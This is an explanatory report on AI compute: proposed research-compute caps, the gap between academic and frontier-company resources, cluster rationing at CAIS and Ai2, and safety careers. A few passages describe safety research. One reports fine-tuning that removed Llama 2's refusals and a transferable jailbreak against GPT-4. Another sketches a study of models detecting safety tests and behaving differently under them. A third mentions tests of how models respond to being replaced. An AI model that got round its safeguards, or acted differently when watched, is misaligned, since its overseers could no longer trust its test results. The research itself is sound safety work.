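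Risk assessments cover dangers that neither loss nor compute share measures directly, and could allow faster progress where safeguards are good. The AI Futures Project says a well-run system based on them would be ideal. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones that are ten times less efficient, because doing so would lower their assessed risk. But the assessments would require subjective judgment, which an incompetent or malicious government could abuse. A limit on compute shares is cruder, but leaves less to the enforcer's discretion.

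### Objections to disclosures and caps

Much AI research improves both safety and capability, so the boundary of a research cap would be partly arbitrary. Westover and Sheffield reply that the definition only needs to work well enough for pacing. By their standard, restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work, and reasonable experts should usually agree on how to classify a project. They also treat work that needs little compute as unimportant, which lets auditors concentrate on large jobs. This reply is convincing for big training runs and long experiments, but weaker for small experiments that lead to major discoveries, because a compute cap would hardly restrain such experiments.

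Companies may also worry about trade secrets. Competitors could infer from a sudden rise in the share for research that a large training run had begun. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, the public would see only the shares, not the code and data in the logs, and the sampled project descriptions would exclude capability research. But the auditor would need far more detailed access, so companies would have to trust its staff and security. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss data showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Reporting shares after a delay would protect secrets better but would also delay the discovery of a violation.

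Competitors that don't take part would be a harder problem. A company that slowed its software progress to 59 percent of its previous pace for a year would lose about five months of progress, so a competitor less than five months behind could catch up. The AI Futures Project considers a slowdown limited to the United States quite valuable despite competition from China, but wants to replace it with an international one as early as possible. Slower research would also leave fewer new methods for others to copy or steal. Amodei would combine AI safety talks with China and continued export controls on chips, which are meant to preserve the lead that a slowdown would use up. But in Gan's model of a race, a company that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

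Other critics see pacing as a way for leading companies to protect themselves. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The charge is plausible for some versions of pacing. Logging and audits have fixed costs, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. If every company faced the same percentage cap on research compute, those with the most chips would still have the most compute for research. They could also sell customers the compute that the cap kept them from using for research, and buy more chips with the revenue.

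A rule that applied only to the largest developers could put them at a disadvantage. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, a 20 percent cap on capability research would have left OpenAI with about 349,000 H100-equivalents for that work at the end of 2025. If SpaceXAI had been exempt and had used 64 percent of its smaller fleet for capability research, it would have had about 394,000. A small developer without a frontier model would have no new duties. Whether incumbents benefit therefore depends on who has to comply and whether the limit is a percentage or an absolute amount. Amodei runs one of the leading companies, which is a reason to examine those details but doesn't settle whether a slowdown would reduce risk.

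### What companies and governments have adopted

Anthropic appears to have gone furthest toward publishing its compute allocation. Its September 2026 snapshot included the 6 percent figure for safety research. Anthropic said it expected such figures to shift if companies coordinated to slow down, and it planned to let embedded evaluators from several organizations monitor them. Their monitoring would add outside verification, but a single snapshot falls well short of the regular audited reports that Dean and Larsen propose.

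OpenAI and Anthropic have both published data on pretraining loss. Sam Altman said he hoped developers would agree on common limits, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural measure to track and set limits on. OpenAI's publication and Kaplan's reply contribute to that discussion but contain no commitment to stop at a particular level.

The US government has endorsed part of the agenda through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Altman, developers agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices for safety. Amodei says the accord also encouraged steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Neither of these caps research compute, and as of early December 2026 no company or government is publicly known to have adopted such a cap.

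## Research without a frontier company's compute

Caps and disclosures would change how a frontier company divides its chips. Most AI researchers get no share of those chips, because they work at universities, nonprofits and smaller companies. Their lack of compute limits what they can study and how well outsiders can check what frontier companies report.

### The size of the gap

A typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time in 2024, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. These figures come from a survey cited by Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

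In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that described its hardware, they multiplied the number of GPUs in the largest setup by the peak speed of one GPU with 16-bit numbers. The median rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which equals four of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100, or about 1.3 H100s. The median grew almost 14-fold in five years, while OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two. The comparison is rough, since only half of the 2025 papers gave both the type and the number of their GPUs.

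Shared clusters are larger but still small next to a company's fleet. Stanford is one of the richest universities in the world, and the cluster its institute for human-centered AI opened in fall 2024 has 40 H100s, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*. OpenAI had more than 40,000 times as much compute as that cluster at the end of 2025.

Allen and Taufer report that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. Epoch AI found none from academia. Much of this difference comes from funding. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) notes that the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defense academic AI research in 2021, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

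Academics mostly study large models that companies have made. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. About three quarters had a senior author at a university. Only 13 percent of all the papers dealt with pre-training, while 49 percent dealt with running models and 36 percent with adapting already trained models.

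### What four chips can do

Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors, whose projects lasted a median of 123 days. The table shows how long four A100s at 25 percent utilization would need for the earlier examples of safety research.

| Work | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|
| Train a known flaw into a model with 100 billion parameters | 2 days |
| Record that model's internal activity over 10 billion tokens | 10 weeks |
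| Pre-train a model a tenth of the size on filtered data | 6 years |
| Pre-train the full-sized model on filtered data | 600 years |

Memory is a second limit. At two bytes per parameter, the large model takes up 200 gigabytes, and four A100s hold at most 320. Training all its parameters in the usual way takes about 16 bytes each, or 1,600 gigabytes, so the team would have to train a small add-on instead. A trillion-parameter model wouldn't fit on the four chips even at one byte per parameter.

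The same chips are enough to train small models. A model with a billion parameters takes between four and five days to train on 20 billion tokens, so a team could train about 27 of them in 123 days. That is a reasonable number for comparing methods, provided the research question doesn't depend on scale.

### Whether more chips bring more citations

Chen and colleagues found that papers with more hardware rank somewhat higher in citations. They compared papers from the same year and conference, on the same topic, with similar numbers of authors and organizations. Ten times the GPU capability was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Adding GPU capability to the statistical model explained only 0.4 percent more of the variation in rank. When they ranked papers against a broader research field, the difference shrank to 1.3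 points, and the interval included zero.

GPU capability was also far more concentrated than citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU capability accounted for 84 to 90 percent of all GPU capability but only 27 to 32 percent of citations. About 14.5 percent of these papers ranked in the top tenth by citations, compared with 9.1 percent of the others.

The association looks stronger in raw citation counts, where ten times the capability went with 61 percent more citations. A few famous papers weigh heavily in raw counts, so large experiments may matter more for producing a rare success than for improving an ordinary paper. Having more GPUs also predicted awards, but having newer hardware did not.

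Hao and colleagues reached broadly similar results with weaker data. Citations rose modestly with the number of GPUs and more clearly with total computing speed. Only about 17 percent of the papers gave the number of GPUs. When the researchers could compare a paper with its author's own answer, 46 percent of authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated, often for experiments left out of the paper.

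The study goes further than its evidence when it concludes that more GPU power makes a paper more likely to appear at a top conference. Only one of the eight conferences releases its rejected papers, and the accepted and rejected papers there used very similar hardware.

### Papers that nobody could write

These results seem to clash with earlier warnings about unequal access to compute, which might lead one to expect chips to predict citations better than they do. In 2020, Ahmed and Wahed described a "de-democratization" of AI research, in which large companies and elite universities pull ahead because they have the compute. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that the divide threatens both academic contributions and independent scrutiny.

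A correlation between chips and citations can't show how much the chips themselves help. Groups with many GPUs also tend to have experienced researchers, famous names and good connections, which also attract citations. When Chen and colleagues allowed for authors' earlier citations and similar factors, the gain from ten times the hardware fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 points, but they couldn't measure every factor. Managers may also give more chips to projects that already look promising. Both problems would make chips look more useful than they are.

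Other problems work in the opposite direction. The study compares papers on the same topic, but compute affects which topics a group can choose. Work on agents and code models used much more hardware than work on syntax. If a shortage of chips pushes a researcher from agents to syntax, a comparison within topics does not measure the loss.

Most importantly, the studies include only papers that were written. Suppose academics have 100 equally good ideas, of which 60 need four GPUs each and 40 need a thousand each. They test the 60 and publish the results. If industry papers are no better on average, the studies will find no correlation between GPUs and citations, even though academics couldn't test the other 40 ideas.

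Citation studies therefore only partly address the warnings. They give good evidence that a researcher with few chips can still do influential work and that counting GPUs is a poor way to judge a paper, but little evidence about research that a shortage of chips prevented. The citation data also end with papers from 2023, before the largest recent increases in company compute.

### Whether outsiders can check companies' claims

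Citations are also a poor measure of scrutiny, because a failed attempt to reproduce a company's result may receive few. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that groups without industrial compute can study efficient methods and small models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. Chesterman and Loy add that readers of research on closed models can't see the training data and design they would need to judge a result. They think this weakens universities' claim to be independent judges of knowledge.

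The strength of this argument depends on the claim. Outsiders can often check how a model behaves, but they can seldom check what caused the behavior. Suppose a company reports that filtering its training data made a model refuse dangerous requests without making it less useful. An outsider can buy access and test whether the model refuses. To check that the filtering was the cause, the outsider would have to train a second model without the filter, which is the 600-year job in the table.

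More chips would only partly solve this problem, because a university with a frontier-sized cluster would still lack the company's data and code. Others could check the claim with far less compute if the company gave them both versions of the model, or let evaluators work inside the company with access to its records.

Marciniak's main concern is whether researchers can test claims without depending on the companies they are evaluating, though Marciniak doesn't claim they have a right to unlimited compute. Chesterman and Loy make a related point about which subjects get studied, citing evidence that companies focus their safety research on work before deployment, such as alignment and testing, and give less support to research on problems that appear in use, such as bias.

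### Substitutes for a large fleet

Open-weight models are the most direct substitute, because someone else has already paid for the training. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity, train it further and repeat an experiment years later on the same parameters. Meta's Llama models were the most common choice in the papers that Hao and colleagues examined.

One team using the Center for AI Safety's cluster cut the rate at which Llama 2 refused harmful requests to below 1 percent with a few hundred dollars of further training, according to the center's *Compute Cluster*. Another team using the cluster found an automated way to get past the safeguards of GPT-4, a closed model. It searched for the attack on small open-weight models, then found that the same text worked on closed ones.

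Researchers who have a model's weights may still not know how the company trained it. Chesterman and Loy describe "open-washing", in which a company publishes parameters and some code but withholds the training data and testing methods. A researcher can find a flaw in such a model but be unable to trace it to the data. Results from open models may also not apply to closed models that were trained differently, and the supply of open models depends on companies continuing to publish them.

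Outside groups can pay for access to closed models, which lets them test the newest released model without owning a chip. But they can't see the model's parameters, and the provider may change or withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the test. Terms of service can also restrict their research. Researchers at poorer universities often depend on free versions, which companies can restrict at any time.

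Cloud credits, which let researchers use a provider's chips for free, carry a similar risk. Marciniak argues that they can steer research toward topics that suit the provider's platform. Chen and colleagues also warn that a study done entirely through paid access may seem to use no compute, even though it relies on a great deal of someone else's.

Software progress reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, which eventually helps everyone. At Epoch AI's central estimate of this progress, a team with four A100s would have to wait a little over three years before it could train a model as capable as the full-sized one in the table within a 123-day project. The wait would be about eleven years at the low end of Epoch AI's range and about two years at the high end. It could be longer for small teams if the best new methods work mainly at large scale.

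By then, frontier companies would have newer models. A three-year delay matters little for a lasting question, such as how language models store facts, but it matters a lot for a new danger, because outsiders could study it only after millions of people had used the model.

Work on small models avoids the wait and gives researchers full control over the training data. But methods can become more or less useful as models grow, so companies still have to test the results on large models.

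Small models are sometimes what users need. Chesterman and Loy cite Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds language tools for African languages. These languages have little digital text and offer little profit, so a frontier company has less reason to work on them. The network's success comes more from how its members organize their work than from the size of any member's cluster, though Chesterman and Loy call such groups exceptions.

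### How smaller companies keep up

Smaller AI companies use several of the same substitutes, but they need to sell a product as well as publish a result. Their main advantage is that they can follow frontier companies and skip many of the failed experiments those companies paid for.

Training costs give a rough estimate of how far a follower might lag behind a frontier company. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about 15 times as much as MiniMax's did over four quarters. If methods improve tenfold a year and the follower can learn all of them, a fifteenfold difference in compute puts it about 14 months behind. Epoch AI's range for the rate of improvement gives a lag of eight months to four years. Because each company's total covers several models, these estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

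Distillation can shorten the lag. MiniMax allegedly collected 13 million answers from Claude. If each contained 1,000 tokens, they would cost about $325,000 at the list price for Claude Opus 4.6, or 0.2 percent of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in nine months. However, distillation mostly gives a model abilities that the original model already has, and the original model's owner can try to block the accounts involved.

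A company can also skip pre-training and adapt an open-weight model to one market, such as law or medicine. The further training can be very cheap, and the company competes on its data and its knowledge of customers. It still has to pay for inference, and it depends on someone else to release the next base model.

None of these routes makes it easy to take the lead, because they work best when someone else has already shown what is possible. For the same reason, followers would lose something if frontier companies published less or stopped releasing open weights.

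### Public computing programs

Governments try to narrow the gap with shared machines. The United States has two main programs. ACCESS, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds, gives researchers time on supercomputers and has served more than 2,000 institutions. It approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through competitive review, so a small first project can start much sooner than a large one. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

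The current ACCESS award ends in 2027. In September 2026 the NSF gave $35 million to a new NAIRR Operations Center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The new center is working out how a permanent program will run. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026, though the NSF money is mainly for organizing a service rather than for chips.

Free computing time doesn't automatically reach the researchers who lack it. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up 71 percent of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three quarters of the computing time. Writing a proposal takes time and support staff, which these universities have. Grants are also getting harder to win, with the NSF funding 19 percent of proposals in fiscal year 2025, down from 26 percent. In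 states that get special federal support because they attract little research money, the median leading university spends $6.1 million a year on all computing research, less than half the cost of the full-sized run in the table.

Europe relies more on a few large public machines. The UK's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000. JUPITER belongs to EuroHPC, a joint supercomputing program of the EU and other European countries. Each GH200 contains an H100-class GPU, so the two machines together have less than 2 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

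They are still large enough to change what academics could attempt. All of Isambard-AI, at the utilization assumed above, could finish the 600-year job in about 51 days. But every other user would have to wait seven weeks, so a public machine will rarely be given over to one group for that long. Competition for time on such machines has also grown as governments have invited more users. *Compute for Good*, a 2024 report, describes how the EU changed its rules that year to open its AI supercomputers to startups and other small companies.

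### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, runs a free cluster for safety research only. In 2025, CAIS's website gave the cluster's size as 256 A100s, while its technical documentation listed ten machines with eight A100s each, or 80 in total. The documentation is probably more reliable for that date because it is more specific. Even 256 A100s equal only about 80 H100s.

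The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) rations its computing power mainly by limiting who can use it. In 2025 it accepted new outside applications only from researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a charitable funder. Each project needs approval, and its leader can add up to four collaborators. Access lasts until one of three review dates a year, which follow major conference deadlines. Researchers who want to continue a project have to report on their work.

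Approved projects have no limit on GPU-hours, but several rules restrict large jobs. The scheduler gives them lower priority, and any job stops after 48 hours unless staff approve a longer run. In 48 hours, one machine with eight A100s performs about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations at 25 percent utilization, slightly fewer than are needed to train a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. A team can save its progress and resume later, but it has to rejoin the queue. Early-career users can work only on certain machines.

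The center also excludes research that improves general capabilities, including work that makes models safer only by making them more capable. Some proposals for pacing would use a similarly strict definition of safety research. As a small charity, the center can judge each project in advance, but an auditor at a frontier company would have to classify a huge number of jobs after they ran.

### How Ai2 rations its chips

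Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle that publishes open models, has far more compute but still not nearly enough for its researchers. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* reports that about 150 of them share thousands of H100s and newer Nvidia chips, and that at any moment they want two to three times as many GPUs as the institute has.

Until recently, researchers set a priority for each job and could protect it from preemption, which means being stopped to make room for a more important job. Each team's protected jobs could use only a limited number of GPUs at once. Researchers gave up nothing by asking for high priority, so eventually every job that ran had it and the setting became useless. Some researchers also left empty jobs running to hold GPUs they might need later, because a new debugging job could wait for hours. Engineers spent much of their time persuading colleagues to stop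 protected jobs on faulty machines.

Ai2 then gave important projects their own GPUs. Some of those GPUs sat idle while other teams waited, because teams are ready to run large experiments at different times.

The current system gives each project a share of GPU time instead of particular chips. Managers divide the time at each level of the organization. In Ai2's example, Program A gets 70 percent of a cluster and gives half of that to Project A1:

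0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35

On a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, Project A1 would therefore get an average of 350 GPUs, or 8,400 GPU-hours a day. Protected time counts against this budget. A researcher who runs an empty job to hold eight GPUs for 12 hours uses 96 GPU-hours that the project could have used for experiments. Jobs without a budget can still use idle GPUs, but the scheduler may stop them when a funded job arrives. A funded job gets a guaranteed minimum running time, after which the scheduler may stop it too.

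Managers set the shares before they know which experiments will succeed. Ai2 reasons that nobody can forecast demand for GPUs, because it depends on research results, but leaders can decide in advance how much each line of research matters to the institute.

PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's account, reports that teams received 98 percent of their promised GPU time in a 30-day trial, and that the worst-served of 15 allocations received 90 percent. Nine in ten debugging jobs started within 30 seconds, whereas one in ten had waited two hours or more before the change. Repairs needing human help fell by 74 percent because jobs now leave a faulty machine when their minimum time ends.

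Some users are worse off. Interactive sessions, in which a researcher works directly on a GPU, are now protected for at most eight hours. Large jobs can wait longer because free GPUs are scattered across the cluster, a problem Ai2 is still investigating.

The GPUs were assigned to jobs 98 percent of the time both before and after the change, so the new system didn't make more compute available. It changed which jobs ran and how long people waited. It's harder to tell whether the compute went to better research, since a project can receive its full share and use it badly. Managers could also give too little compute to an unusual idea that later proves important.

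Measuring how much of its promised computing time a team receives would be useful at a frontier company too. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no agreed figure to compare with the chips it received. A scheduler like Ai2's would have produced that figure every month.

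## What compute means for a research career

A new AI safety researcher's choice of employer or training program largely determines how many chips they can use. It also affects what they can publish and who picks their research questions. Frontier companies have by far the most compute but control their researchers' work more closely than universities do. Nonprofits, government institutes and fellowships offer other combinations of compute and freedom.

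### Where new safety researchers work

| Workplace | Compute | Publishing | Choice of question | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | A share of a very large fleet | The company decides | Mostly follows company priorities | Strong skills, sometimes many years of experience |
| University | About four GPUs for a typical researcher (2024) | Mostly free | Wide, within what funders support | Usually a doctoral program |
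| Nonprofit | From almost none to thousands of GPUs | Often free, but evaluators must protect companies' secrets | Follows the organization's mission | Varies by organization |
| Government institute | Enough for long tests of frontier models | Security and agreements with developers may limit it | Follows public priorities | A job application and background checks |
| Fellowship | About $8,000 to $16,000 a month | A public paper is often the goal | The fellow and a mentor decide | Competitive selection, often with no PhD required |

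Anthropic had about 52,000 H100-equivalents for safety research at the end of 2025, according to the earlier estimate. If we assume 500 people shared them, each would have had about 100. A fellow with $15,000 a month can rent about 10 H100s around the clock at two dollars per chip-hour. The typical academic's four GPUs, if they are A100s, provide about as much compute as 1.3 H100s.

Company researchers may give up some freedom in exchange for access to chips. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a 2025 forum post that argues against joining any frontier company, warns that a binding agreement may stop researchers from taking an important safety method elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated August 2024) says that until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not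 to criticize it.

University researchers can publish more freely, but money still influences what they study. Allen and Taufer point out that faculty who need grants for promotion may reasonably choose a fundable topic over the one they consider most important.

Many safety researchers work outside both systems. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field built its own training programs, funding and ways to publish, partly because some researchers expect transformative AI too soon to wait for academic journals. Publishing this way lets newcomers release results while the models they studied are still current. The article warns that the field may be replacing academia's problems with new ones. For example, a researcher trained, funded and read by the same community may get little criticism from outside it.

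### What fellowships pay for

Fellowships are the easiest places to compare, because they advertise their compute budgets. The table below compares the Anthropic Fellows program with MATS, a nonprofit that pairs new researchers with mentors from companies, nonprofits and government.

| Program | Length | Stipend | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
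| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027, non-technical | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $8,000 a month |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week (mid-2026 terms) | About $15,000 a month |

The maximum monthly compute budget at MATS roughly quadrupled within three cohorts. Its winter fellows also get housing, meals and travel, and can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months with further compute. More than 80 percent of those who apply get it.

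These budgets are generous by academic standards, but AI agents could use them up quickly. At the $2,400 a day that OpenAI's median researcher used in October 2026, a fellow would spend a $15,000 monthly budget in just over six days. Most fellows will therefore have to ration both their agents and their experiments.

A fellowship at a company also doesn't provide the same access as a job there. According to the terms for its mid-2026 cohorts, Anthropic expects fellows to work mainly with outside infrastructure, such as open models and public interfaces. Their work is easier to publish because it depends less on company secrets. Fellows have released a tool for tracing how open models reach their answers, and have tested how 16 models from several companies behave when faced with replacement. Mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one to develop with the mentor.

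Neither program requires experience in machine learning. Anthropic says it cares more about the ability to do research than about credentials, and has accepted physicists and mathematicians. MATS looks for strong reasoning and research potential, and its policy track also recruits people from fields such as national security.

### How a newcomer gets chips

Doctoral students usually start with their supervisor's allocation. They can begin right away without writing a proposal, but they depend on the supervisor's past success and current priorities. A student with a better idea may still have fewer GPUs because their group is new. Even on a shared cluster such as the Center for AI Safety's, a student's access may depend on knowing an approved project leader.

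Grants let researchers choose their own projects, but winning one takes time. At the NSF's 2025 success rate of 19 percent, a researcher with average chances writes about 5.3 proposals for each award, up from 3.8 at the earlier rate of 26 percent. If a proposal takes a month, that adds about six weeks of writing per award. Allen and Taufer describe how early success makes later grants easier to win, because well-funded universities can pay for proposal staff and free their researchers from teaching. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission gave applicants about six weeks to respond to a $293 million call for AI research in March 2026, which favors teams that already exist. An NSF program for early-career computing faculty, which had supported people outside the most research-intensive universities, is now inactive.

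Researchers with cloud credits or fellowship budgets avoid some of these barriers, but experienced users still get more out of the same money. At $2 per chip-hour, $15,000 buys 7,500 chip-hours. A researcher who reaches 25 percent utilization gets two and a half times as many useful operations from those hours as a beginner who reaches 10 percent. The beginner may also lose days to a failed job that a nearby colleague could have fixed. Mentors and research managers can therefore help a new researcher as much as a larger budget.

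New employees at a company or large institute join a team's queue. They may have access to thousands of chips, but managers have usually divided the compute before the new employees arrive. A newcomer with an unplanned idea may be able to run a short test on idle GPUs, which Ai2 makes available to jobs without a budget, but still has to persuade someone senior before running a large experiment.

### One study at three budgets

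Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can distinguish a safety test from ordinary use, and whether it behaves better when it can. The researcher runs the model on 10 billion tokens from both settings and records its internal activity, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the setting from that activity alone. Because the probe might be detecting only differences in wording, the researcher checks it on tests written to resemble ordinary requests. Finally, the researcher suppresses the signal the probe detects to see whether the model's behavior changes.

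For an open model with 100 billion parameters, one pass over the text costs:

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP ≈ 2,250 chip-hours ≈ $4,500

This estimate uses the earlier assumptions of 25 percent utilization and two dollars an hour for an H800. If the study needs ten passes, including repeats, it costs $45,000. The table compares this with the costs for a small model with one billion parameters and a hypothetical frontier model that uses a trillion parameters per token.

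| Model | Cost of ten passes | What the study can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | $450 | Whether the method finds a planted signal, and what training produces it | Whether capable models develop the signal on their own |
| Medium, open | $45,000 | Whether a fairly capable model has the signal, and whether it affects behavior | Whether closed frontier models are the same, and what caused the signal |
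| Frontier, closed | $450,000 | Whether the newest model's test results are misleading | What caused the signal, unless the company trains another version |

The small study would take about a week on an academic's four A100s. The medium one would take two years on the same chips, but would fit within the $60,000 that an Anthropic fellow gets over four months. Only a company, or someone working with one, could do the frontier study.

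The cause of the signal is easier to test in small models. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens costs about $270, so a researcher could train ten versions for about $2,700, five with text about AI testing and five without. If only the models trained with that text developed the signal, that would be good evidence that the text caused it. With 100 times the parameters and 100 times the text, each version would cost about $2.7 million. The small study can therefore identify a cause that researchers running the frontier study could only guess at, though the explanation may not hold for a larger model.

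A fellow could combine the approaches. Ten passes on models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters would cost just under $50,000 and show whether the signal gets stronger with size. Three sizes are weak evidence of how a model ten times larger than any of them would behave, particularly if a company trained it differently. But a clear trend would give a company or an embedded evaluator a good reason to repeat the study on a frontier model.

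Even at the frontier, access to a model's parameters may be a bigger obstacle than chips. A simple probe can often learn from far less text. With a hundredth of the tokens, the frontier study would cost $4,500, which many university groups could afford, but they still couldn't run it because the company doesn't share the model's parameters.

### What happens to skills when code is cheap

AI agents make some research skills less scarce. A fellow might have 80 working days, $60,000 and a series of experiments that cost $1,000 each in chip time. If each experiment takes three days to code, the fellow can run 26 and have more than half the budget left. If agents cut the coding to half a day, the fellow has time for 160 experiments but money for only 60, or 50 if the agents cost $200 per experiment.

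Coding speed limits the first fellow, while chips limit the second, who has to decide which experiments to leave out. If one experiment in five teaches the second fellow something useful, 60 experiments give 12 useful results. A fellow who chose experiments well enough to learn something useful from two in five would get 24, as many as a fellow with average judgment and twice the computing budget.

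This seems to favor experienced researchers, who have seen more ideas fail. But models are learning to choose experiments too. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn reported in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts on eight open-ended research tasks. If that result carries over to ordinary projects, a newcomer could get from a model some of the judgment that used to take years to acquire. That would reduce the advantage of experience and increase that of having chips. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labor on a fixed stock of chips makes each additional chip 46 percent more valuable.

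The result may apply less well to questions without a clear score. An agent can measure whether a change lowered a model's error rate, but has more trouble telling whether a model that passes an honesty test is honest. For now, newcomers probably gain most from learning to spot flawed experiments and to find questions they can answer using a small model. It is hard to predict how long those skills will stay scarce, given how quickly coding skill became less scarce.

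### Where trainees and graduates go

Agents could also reduce the number of junior jobs, since many junior researchers start with the well-defined tasks that agents do best. OpenAI's survey on trading headcount for agents suggests this too, but it didn't separate junior from senior staff. The hiring figures for safety research don't yet show a decline. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 employees. Neither figure shows how many beginners get permanent jobs.

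Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship program since early 2025, and that over 35 percent of those from past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on safety. MATS reports that 75 percent of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and that 10 percent have co-founded active startups in the field. These numbers are good evidence that fellows go on to get safety jobs, but weaker evidence that the fellowships are the reason, because both programs choose promising applicants, some of whom would have found safety work anyway.

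Fellowships provide mentors, contacts and time as well as compute. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) reports that applicants highly value mentors who work at frontier companies, and that some apply mainly because they see a fellowship as a fast route to a job at one. To measure the effect of compute, a program could give randomly chosen fellows larger compute budgets and compare their later work with that of other fellows. Comparing fellows with unsuccessful applicants would not separate the effect of compute from everything else that differs between the two groups.

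According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024*, roughly 41 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2011, and 42 percent went to academia. By 2022, 71 percent went to industry and 20 percent to academia. Much of this shift came before companies greatly expanded their computing power after ChatGPT, so the recent compute gap can't explain all of it.

Pay is an obvious alternative explanation for why graduates go to industry. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. A MATS extension pays the equivalent of about $92,000 a year. Companies also have unreleased models, large engineering teams and many more openings than universities have faculty posts. If compute were the main attraction, graduates who work on theory should be less likely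 to leave than those who train large models, even with similar job offers. Universities that bought large clusters should also keep more of their graduates. Such comparisons would be better evidence of compute's influence than the overall share of graduates going to industry.

### Whether to join a frontier company

80,000 Hours makes the best-known case for taking some of these jobs. A safety researcher inside a company may have stronger models, more compute, better infrastructure and more capable colleagues. Someone who writes safety policies can work directly with the people who must follow them. 80,000 Hours also credits Anthropic's 2023 safety policy with influencing similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But its rule of thumb is to avoid jobs whose main effect is to speed up the arrival of transformative AI, and it says most jobs at these companies have that effect.

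Part of this advice is now out of date. In 2024, the guide described post-training work as less likely to speed up progress than building larger models. Reinforcement learning has since become a major source of new abilities, so it is now hard to tell from a post-training job title whether the work increases risk.

Carlsmith's career shows that access to decisions can matter more than access to chips. Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, despite thinking that the technology such companies are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. Carlsmith thought working there might be the best available way to help.

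In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asks safety-minded staff to quit. Bengio concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public, but argues that their work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because safety efforts can conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. Bengio also rejects the argument that a company must win the race because only it would use the technology responsibly.

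Bengio's alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Spent entirely on renting chips at two dollars an hour each, that would provide about 11,400 H100s for a year, or about a fifth of the estimate for Anthropic's safety research. Salaries will take some of the money, and it may have to last for several years. Researchers who leave a company would therefore have fewer chips, but not necessarily as few as a university group has. Bengio has an interest in recruiting for LawZero, just as frontier companies have an interest in keeping their staff.

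Access to chips is a weaker reason to join a safety team than it first appears. If the team has a fixed allocation of 1,000 chips, a new member shares them without increasing the total. Joining helps only if the new member uses the chips better than colleagues would have, or persuades managers to provide more. Leaving also has a limited effect, since the remaining staff can use the chips. But a team can also lose influence when someone leaves, as OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently did when it lost Ilya Sutskever's support.

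Some people stay in a job because they expect a less careful person to replace them. 80,000 Hours considers this a weak excuse for doing harmful work. A company usually hires the applicant it expects to do the job best, so the next choice would probably achieve less. The same reasoning supports joining if the work is useful, so a researcher still has to judge whether the work is useful or harmful.

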